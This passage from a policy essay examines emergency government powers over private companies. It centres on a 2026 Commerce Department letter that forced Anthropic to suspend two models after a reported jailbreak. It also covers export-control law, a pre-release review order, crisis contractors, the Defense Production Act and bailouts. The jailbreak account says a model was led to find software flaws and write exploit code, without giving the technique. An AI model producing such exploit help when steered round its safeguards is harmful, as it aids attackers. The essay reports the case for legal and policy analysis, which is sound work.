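The US Commerce Department can act even faster by sending an is-informed letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for specified exports, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that it does not publish them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two models was one of these letters.

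Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the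 company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

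*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. In the government's version, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter gave a related reason, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Dawn. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

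Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. It said that no safeguard in the industry can stop every jailbreak, and that nearly all new releases would halt if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow one. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear standards.

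Anthropic's first statement did not mention that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company disclosed this on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and added that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the tests of other models itself. Officials gave conclusions but no test results that outsiders could check. They may have known something they could not disclose. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks described, taking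 a few weeks to study it would have been dangerous, so the order's speed is easier to defend than its scope.

The order's scope was odd because it restricted only foreigners, though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The department seems to have chosen an export law because it was the one that let it act by the evening.

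The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation-technology startup that used Anthropic's models, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on June 23. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back online the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government more early access to its models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

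The department's procedure became public in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department can create a new licence requirement by letter without their formal approval. Issuing a letter this way removes one of the few checks fast enough for an emergency, since another department can read a draft in an afternoon. Kessler denied that the decision had rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary pre-release review.

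### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order relied on an export law, but Anthropic's customers never received a copy of either model. They typed prompts and got answers from the company's servers. The main legal dispute is whether this counts as an export.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Both apply to exports and similar transfers. The rules also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's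 home country, so how far the controls reach within the United States depends partly on what counts as a "release".

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release of technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside the export rules, and that companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

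The government would probably point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access alone may therefore leak some of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct some of a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

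Rozenshtein suggests another possibility, that a model's answer could itself be the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer might contain such information, for instance if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. The government's claim is strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. An order covering only the weights would have shut out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, including people needed to fix the safeguards, but would not have affected public access.

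The letter's scope is also a problem, because it covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and the military-intelligence rule applies only to named countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The challengers have the better argument about ordinary users. If remote access is an export, the department could apply the same reasoning to many cloud AI services besides Anthropic's. But the order lasted only a week after Legion sued. As with the steel plants, the government got what it wanted from a temporary measure without first having to win in court.

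### A test for any shortcut

An agency that acts within hours can still publish its written reasons, take comments afterwards, set an expiry date and provide a way to revoke the measure. These steps take little time, and most of the work can wait until the measure is in force. They are a useful test of an emergency measure because an agency has few good excuses for leaving them out.

| | Interim final rules | Emergency use authorizations | The June 2026 letter |
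|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Required | Required | A stated risk, with little detail |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | No, though Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
| Comment afterwards | Usually invited, often without a final response | Not required | None |
| Expiry date | None required | No fixed date; depends on the health secretary's declaration | None reported |
| Route to revocation | A new regulation or a lawsuit | The FDA can revoke when the criteria no longer hold | The department's discretion |

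Emergency use authorizations do best on this test, mainly because the law specifies when the FDA may revoke them. The hydroxychloroquine authorization meets most of the test but was still a poor decision. The test can show whether outsiders are able to find and correct an agency's mistake, but it does not stop the agency from making one. The vaccine trials and the public meeting of experts did more to prevent mistakes.

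Most interim final rules have no expiry date. A bill in the last Congress, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have ended an interim rule after 180 days unless the agency had started the ordinary process to replace it. Since agencies never finalized 64 of the 116 interim rules that GAO examined, this limit seems an easy improvement to defend. It would not have prevented the steel plants' delay, which lasted only five months.

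The letter to Anthropic does worst. The department had good reason to keep the jailbreak technique secret, since publishing it would help attackers, but it could still have published the legal basis for the order, a summary of the danger and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. It could also have made the order lapse after 30 days unless it published findings that justified a renewal. An order on these terms would have taken the models offline just as fast. The department lifted the real order after 18 days, so it would not have needed a renewal.

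## Relying on private firms for expertise and capacity

The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in an evening by sending one letter. But most crises call for things a letter can't produce, such as vaccine doses or a reliable price for bad mortgages. Private firms often already have the factories and specialists to provide these, while a government would need years to build and hire its own.

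Relying on private firms has drawbacks besides the expense. Officials who cannot do the work themselves struggle to tell whether a firm is doing it well. A firm that knows the government has no alternative can demand better terms. The firms with the most relevant experience often got it by working for the companies that the government is now rescuing or regulating.

### BlackRock and the New York Fed

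When the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to fail in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy it by financing the purchase of about $30 billion of its mortgage-related assets. The New York Fed did not have enough people who could value such assets, so it hired the asset manager BlackRock, and later gave it two more portfolios to manage from the rescue of AIG. The US Government Accountability Office found that BlackRock earned $181.8 million from this work between 2008 and 2010.

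BlackRock did not have to compete for this work. POGO's *Letter to Congress Raising Concerns About Bailout Private Asset Managers' Conflicts* (2009), from a watchdog group, complained of three no-bid contracts and noted that the New York Fed had settled the fees for the Bear Stearns work only after awarding it. Such awards were normal at the time. According to GAO, the regional Federal Reserve banks signed 103 contracts worth $659.4 million for their emergency programmes, and 79% of the money went to firms that had faced no competition. Officials said they had no time for bidding, and in some cases this was plainly true, as when they chose the manager of one programme the day after announcing it. But urgency at the start does not explain why some of these contracts lasted more than two years and could have run for ten. Federal agencies generally have to limit emergency contracts to one year,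 but this rule does not bind the New York Fed.

BlackRock also managed similar assets for other clients, whose interests could conflict with the government's. It had earlier valued the AIG assets for AIG itself, which was one reason the New York Fed chose it. The New York Fed relied mainly on contracts that required firms to keep their crisis staff apart from their other business. In December 2008 it asked thirteen firms to disclose any conflicts in writing, and only five replied. One of the five reported no conflicts, but an affiliate of that firm then borrowed from one of the emergency programmes. The New York Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, from a public list of borrowers. GAO found no case in which a conflict had damaged the policy, and the New York Fed eventually recovered its loans on all three portfolios at a profit. This outcome is reassuring, but the controls are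 less so, because the New York Fed was poorly placed to notice a conflict.

The Federal Reserve turned to BlackRock again in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the corporate bond market. It announced a programme to buy corporate bonds, the Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility (SMCCF), and the New York Fed hired BlackRock the next day, again without bidding. This time the terms were much better for the government. The New York Fed's *SMCCF Investment Management Agreement* (2020) required BlackRock to act as a fiduciary, putting the programme's interests first. It also allowed the New York Fed to replace BlackRock at any time and required BlackRock to organise its work so that replacing it would be easy.

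The fees were also small. BloombergQuint's *BlackRock’s Role as Fed Adviser Confers More ‘Clout’ Than Fees* describes an administration fee that started at $2 million a quarter and fell to $750,000, plus 0.025% on the first $10 billion of bonds. The portfolio reached only about $14.2 billion, and more than half of it was in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of bonds and trade like shares. The percentage fee on the bonds therefore came to less than $2 million a year. Buying ordinary bonds is also much easier than valuing Bear Stearns's mortgages, so harder bargaining does not fully explain the better terms.

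Buying ETFs created an obvious conflict of interest because BlackRock sells them. SWFI's *BlackRock’s iShares Purchases Outweigh Vanguard* (2020) reports that BlackRock's own funds made up the largest share of the programme's early purchases. BlackRock charged nothing for managing the ETF holdings and agreed to hand back the fees it earned on its own ETFs, according to Financial Advisor's copy of the Bloomberg article. But one law professor said the government's endorsement gave the firm "a lot of clout". Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, objected that BlackRock employees who left the programme had to wait only two weeks before joining other parts of the firm, and that the New York Fed could shorten that wait.

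The New York Fed had promised to open BlackRock's role to bidding once the urgent need had passed, as The DESK's *Fed begins buying bond ETFs* reported. It replaced the firm as manager of the programme's cash in February 2021, but it began looking for candidates for the main role only that month, after the purchases had ended. It then dropped the search because the programme was closing, as its *FAQs* (2021) explain, and BlackRock kept the main role until the end.

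The New York Fed could probably have held a competition at the start. It hired BlackRock on March 24, and the programme made its first purchase seven weeks later, on May 12. In the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed had once run a full competition for investment managers in four weeks. BlackRock needed some of the seven weeks to prepare, so a competition might have caused a short delay.

### Operation Warp Speed

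Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020. Waiting for trial results before starting to manufacture a vaccine delays it by months, but starting earlier risks producing millions of useless doses. The government took on much of that risk by paying for doses in advance. It backed six vaccines, with two companies working on each of three technologies.

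The terms varied. Pfizer took no federal money for development and signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna, a smaller company, got close to $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion more for its first 100 million doses. Taxpayers would have lost a lot of money if Moderna's vaccine had failed.

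The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines won American authorization in December 2020, followed by Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two candidates never won it. Four authorized vaccines from six unproven candidates is an excellent result, and two failures were reasonable to accept in return. But deliveries started slowly, and by the end of January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had supplied about 64 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

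The programme did worst where it had few suppliers. Officials paid Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, to reserve space at its plant in Baltimore, which made vaccine ingredients for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. In early 2021 workers there contaminated a batch large enough for up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later concluded that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been destroyed because of quality failures at Emergent.

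The government also gave up some openness by routing about $6 billion of the programme's contracts through a private contract manager, which made it harder for outsiders to obtain copies of them. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, had run vaccine research at GSK, whose joint vaccine with Sanofi was one of the six. The government hired him as a contractor, so the ethics rules for federal employees did not require him to sell his GSK shares, worth roughly $10 million. He did sell his Moderna shares.

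The FDA, not Slaoui or the companies, decided whether the vaccines worked. This limited the danger and meant the programme could depend heavily on drug companies for production.

### Britain's VIP lane and Test and Trace

In spring 2020, Britain was competing with other countries for masks and gowns. Officials received thousands of offers, many of them worthless, and needed a way to decide which to read first. They set up a high-priority route, soon known as the "VIP lane", for suppliers that ministers, members of Parliament or senior officials had recommended.

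The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the high-priority lane for protective equipment won contracts (about one in ten), compared with 104 of the 14,892 other suppliers (fewer than one in a hundred). Officials had often failed to record who recommended a supplier, and they had put one firm, PestFix, in the lane by mistake. Some recommendations may have been well founded, but knowing a minister is poor evidence that a company can supply protective equipment.

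In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the VIP lane had breached the legal duty to treat suppliers equally. The judge found that officials considered VIP offers sooner, which was a great advantage at the time. But she granted no remedy, because the two suppliers at issue, PestFix and Ayanda, would very likely have won their contracts anyway.

The health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in 2020–21 and wrote down its value by £8.7 billion. More than half of the loss came from a fall in market prices, which almost any buyer that spring would have suffered. About £3.3 billion was for equipment that was defective or unsuitable for the health service. Getting money back has been slow. In October 2025 a court ordered PPE Medpro, a VIP-lane supplier, to repay £122 million for gowns that it had not shown to be sterile. The day before the ruling, the company had moved to enter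 administration, a form of insolvency.

England's Test and Trace service relied on firms for almost everything, including laboratories, call centres and management. By the end of October 2020 it had signed 407 contracts worth £7 billion, and auditors found that it had awarded most of the money without competition. They credited it with expanding testing very quickly, but it had paid for far more call handlers than it needed. In June 2020 the handlers spent about 1% of their paid time working on cases, against a target of 50%. In early 2021 the service still employed about 2,500 consultants, at an average of roughly £1,100 a day. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find no clear evidence that the service had made a measurable difference to the pandemic.

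Relying on consultants is probably the more important failure. A government has good reason to hire call handlers and consultants in the first month of an emergency, but a service expected to run for two years has time to recruit its own managers. Until it does, the people who know how it works can leave when their contracts end.

### Executive Order 14409

A frontier model is harder for officials to inspect than a box of medical gowns, because the company that built it usually keeps the only copies. President Trump's main response to this problem in 2026 was to ask the companies for access.

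He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things:

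- a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to outside "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose the partners

The order rules out reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit is narrower than it looks, because it covers only that section and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

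The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the order is voluntary in form but creates a substantial structure for reviewing models before release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system is weak because a major developer can decline to take part. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks.

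The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was finished. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had to sue for the contents under the Freedom of Information Act. In Protect Democracy's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains that the executive was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

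In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On October 30 it refused to release anything more. The government's list of withheld records includes the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark, since a developer or a foreign state could learn from it what the NSA looks for. It is harder to see why the government could not at least publish a summary of what it expects from companies.

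### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order does not make it illegal to release a model without permission, so the label depends on what the government has done. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had also begun deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

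The list of withheld records gives Conner's view some support. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving users before they had settled the approval rules.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word, because an ordinary licensing law has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. A company that wants to release a frontier model has to guess what will happen if it refuses a request, using the letter to Anthropic as a guide. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order within days for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The government can reply that a formal licensing law would take months or years to pass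 and would probably be out of date by then. This is a fair argument for flexible criteria, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret.

Officials depend on the companies even to choose the trusted partners. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists the companies had supplied. One of the order's stated aims is to get better cyber defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but many of these are unlikely to be on a frontier developer's list of important customers.

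On September 29, the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord, and President Trump issued another executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The accord makes cooperation more formal, but signatories can withdraw, and it does not cover developers that never signed. If a company did withdraw, the government would have to rely on powers such as the export law it used in June.

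### How far official testers depend on the companies

Official testers depend almost completely on developers for access to closed models, whose weights are private, and can test them before release only if the developer agrees. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency, access to major models before and after release. But as the Congressional Research Service notes, those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require NIST to tell the public about its tests. By contrast, NIST's AI centre tested open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without the company's cooperation, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

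Governments also rely on private firms for computing power. Testers usually reach a closed model through the developer's own servers, so the developer controls how many questions they can ask and could in principle see them. Governments can run open models on their own machines. Britain has given its AI Security Institute access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 advanced chips. Executive Order 14409 came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for developing the benchmark.

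The dependence is weaker for staff, and officials can do more about it. Both countries hired experienced people from AI companies early on. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at NIST's institute, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British one. People from the companies know where to look for problems, but many will have friends, shares or future jobs at the companies they test. Replacing them is hard when most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 and the companies pay several times that. The NSA is better placed than most agencies because it has employed expert hackers for decades. Their expertise helps with the cyber abilities that the order covers, but much less with biological weapons or models that deceive their testers.

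The government can therefore judge a model's hacking abilities reasonably well once it has the model, but it needs the company's consent to get the model in time. It also misses things, such as the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found, which led to the June order.

### What an official can do about it

**Building in-house capacity** is the most complete remedy but also the slowest. It is usually hard to justify because specialists have little to do between crises. The New York Fed, for example, would have struggled to justify keeping a large team of mortgage valuers through the calm years before 2008. AI specialists would have regular work, because companies release new models every few months and somebody has to test each one. The main drawbacks are salaries far above civil-service norms and a steady loss of staff to the companies.

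**Buying from several suppliers** means paying for some that fail, as Operation Warp Speed did, and using more staff to supervise them all. For one 2008 programme, the New York Fed hired four investment managers with identical duties and pay, and no single firm dominated. A government can likewise spread its own use of AI across several developers, so that losing one would not stop its work. It cannot get Anthropic's model from OpenAI, but it can hire several independent groups to test the same model. Each extra group with access adds to the risk that secrets could leak.

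Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of experts, sometimes when they are most needed. During the 2008 crisis, one regional Federal Reserve bank ruled out BlackRock for work on Bank of America because the bank owned a large stake in BlackRock. The New York Fed was more flexible with its own staff. Three days after the AIG rescue, it let a senior official who owned AIG shares keep advising on AIG, partly because the official's work was critical. A strict ban on financial ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Requiring disclosure, barring testers from owning shares in the company whose model they are testing, and setting a waiting period longer than BlackRock's two weeks would exclude fewer of them. Agencies need to set these rules in advance, because nobody will have time to write them during an emergency.

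Publishing contracts costs little, but firms may ask for more money if rivals will see their prices. Officials can black out sensitive details. The New York Fed put its pandemic contracts online, as its *Vendor Information* page shows. Reuters reported BlackRock's initial fees the same week that the New York Fed announced the firm's hiring. Britain's health department was slower, and in February 2021 a court ruled that it had broken the law by failing to publish contract notices within 30 days. The White House's AI framework was still secret more than three months after it was finished.

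## Compelling, seizing or rescuing a private company

Contracts and voluntary schemes work only while a company is willing to take part and can pay its bills. If it refuses, or is about to fail, the government may try to compel it, take it over or rescue it. The table lists the main tools from mild to severe, with their basis in American law. Under the Fifth Amendment, a government that takes private property for public use owes the owner "just compensation", normally the market value. Several of these tools don't require compensation because they leave the owners with their property.

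| Tool | Legal basis | What the owners get | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Defense Production Act | The contract price | The company delivers |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act | The contract price | The company delivers, or the government withdraws the order |
| Temporary seizure | A statute that authorizes it | Payment for the use of the property | The government returns the property, ideally by a deadline in the statute |
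| Equity stake | A statute that allows the investment | The government's loan or investment | The government sells its shares |
| Conservatorship | A special statute for the industry | Usually no payment, though they keep their shares | The conservator releases the company or closes it |
| Outright ownership | A new Act of Congress | The market value of the company | A sale, if the government ever wants one |

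### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It is the main American statute for directing industry in a crisis, though a president can use it without declaring an emergency. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, such as the power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

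Priority orders under the Defense Production Act are routine, and the Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of them a year. The government much more rarely forces a company to make something it would not otherwise have made. In March 2020 President Trump ordered his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, and the company received a $489 million contract for 30,000 of them. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a smaller manufacturer, so the order may have changed little.

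The rules give companies some protection. A supplier can turn down a priority order for a product it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its normal prices and terms. Customers cannot sue it for delays that the government's order caused. But anyone who wilfully disobeys a valid order risks a year in prison.

"National defense" in the Defense Production Act has been interpreted very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration has been spending $1 billion that Congress set aside for the Act in 2025. The projects include up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, which officials announced alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. Armies need energy, but power plants and pipelines are also ordinary industrial policy, and the Act gives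 outsiders little basis for telling which purpose a project serves.

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act also let the president requisition property (take it compulsorily, with compensation), control wages and prices, and settle labour disputes. Congress let all those powers expire in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Act lapsed for most of a year in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025.

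The Act is close to another lapse. The *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a stopgap funding law, extended it only for the stopgap law's own duration, until December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. After a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though existing ones continue, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained after the 2025 expiry. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it sounds because a president can declare a national emergency so freely.

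### Truman and the steel mills

In 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman took over most of the country's steel industry without relying on any statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is still the leading case on whether a president can do this.

The steelworkers' contract ran out at the end of 1951. The union put off a strike while a federal wage board studied the dispute, and in March 1952 the board recommended a raise. The companies refused to pay it without a bigger price increase than the government's price controllers would allow. The union then called a strike for April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize the mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. Truman informed Congress the next morning and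 later wrote that it could reject the seizure, but Congress took no action.

The companies went to court at once and won before a trial judge on April 30. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this order. Truman could not rely on his role as commander in chief, Black reasoned, because taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

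Truman had lawful alternatives to seizing the steel mills. Justice Burton, concurring with Justice Black in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, pointed out that Congress had provided at least two procedures for this kind of emergency. One was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, under which a president can ask a court to halt a strike for 80 days. Congress had considered adding a seizure power to that Act and decided against it. Truman could fairly reply that the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for 99 days. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act was also still in force, but government lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The three dissenters thought the danger to the troops justified a temporary seizure that Congress was free to end.

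Lawyers now rely on Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* more than on Black's. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
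3. When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts can uphold it only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had bypassed them. His view carried weight because he had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941. When the government quoted his old arguments to him, he answered that the aircraft company, unlike the steelmakers, had direct contracts to supply the government. He also suspected that the founders had left out a general emergency power because they expected such powers to "kindle emergencies".

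Truman gave the mills back immediately, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days. The case counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that courts get involved too late and then defer, because these judges refused to defer in wartime, while the government still held the mills. It helped that the companies were rich and well advised, and that the facts were simple enough to argue within weeks.

### Seizures that Congress authorized

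Other presidents had seized far more property with the backing of a statute. A 1916 law let the president take over transport in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to seize the railways at the end of 1917. Three months later Congress set each railway's compensation at its average operating income over three earlier years, and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners got them back in March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion running them.

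The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let Roosevelt seize plants where labour trouble threatened the war effort. The government had to return each plant within 60 days of restoring normal production, and the power would expire six months after the fighting ended. In December 1944 the government seized stores and warehouses belonging to the retailer Montgomery Ward. A trial judge ruled that the Act did not cover a retailer, an appeals court disagreed, and the government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide.

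Owners could claim for losses as well as for the use of their property. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company $2,241.26, the cost of a wage increase that officials had imposed while they controlled its mine.

Even in an urgent crisis, there can be time to pass a statute. In April 2025, the blast furnaces at British Steel's Scunthorpe plant were about to run out of raw materials. Parliament met on a Saturday and, in one day, passed a law that let ministers direct how the company's Chinese owner used the plant, and take control themselves if it disobeyed. An American president would find this harder, because a British government normally controls the Commons. But Truman had several months' warning of the strike and could have asked Congress in advance for the power to seize the steel mills.

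### AIG

The rescue of the insurer AIG in September 2008 looked more like a hostile takeover than a seizure. AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and its customers were demanding cash that it did not have. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances." On September 16 it offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, at an interest rate above 11%, in return for a 79.9% government stake in the company. AIG's board accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy.

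The first loan was too small, so the Federal Reserve and the Treasury enlarged and restructured the rescue several times. At its peak, they had committed about $182 billion. AIG sold many of its businesses to repay them. The Treasury, whose stake had grown to 92% by early 2011, sold its last shares in December 2012, completing the government's exit a little over four years after the rescue began. The government put its total gain at $22.7 billion. That figure leaves out the tax losses that the Treasury let AIG keep, and a profit does not show that the risk was worth taking.

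Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had broken the law, because Section 13(3) let it charge interest but not demand ownership. He awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

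Starr appealed to get damages, and the government appealed the ruling that the stake was illegal. In May 2017 an appeals court threw out that ruling without deciding whether the stake was legal. The judges said that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. So no binding ruling settles whether the Federal Reserve could take 79.9% of a company as a condition of a loan, and Wheeler's reasoning on damages suggests that shareholders of a failing company have little to gain by suing.

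Congress had by then changed the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits section 13(3) to programmes with "broad-based eligibility", which the Federal Reserve interprets as at least five eligible borrowers. The Fed cannot design a programme to save one company from bankruptcy, and the Treasury secretary must approve any programme. The corporate bond purchases of 2020 met these conditions because many companies qualified, but another loan like AIG's would not. Dodd-Frank gives the government a separate procedure for winding up a large failing financial firm, in which shareholders take the first losses and the managers responsible lose their jobs.

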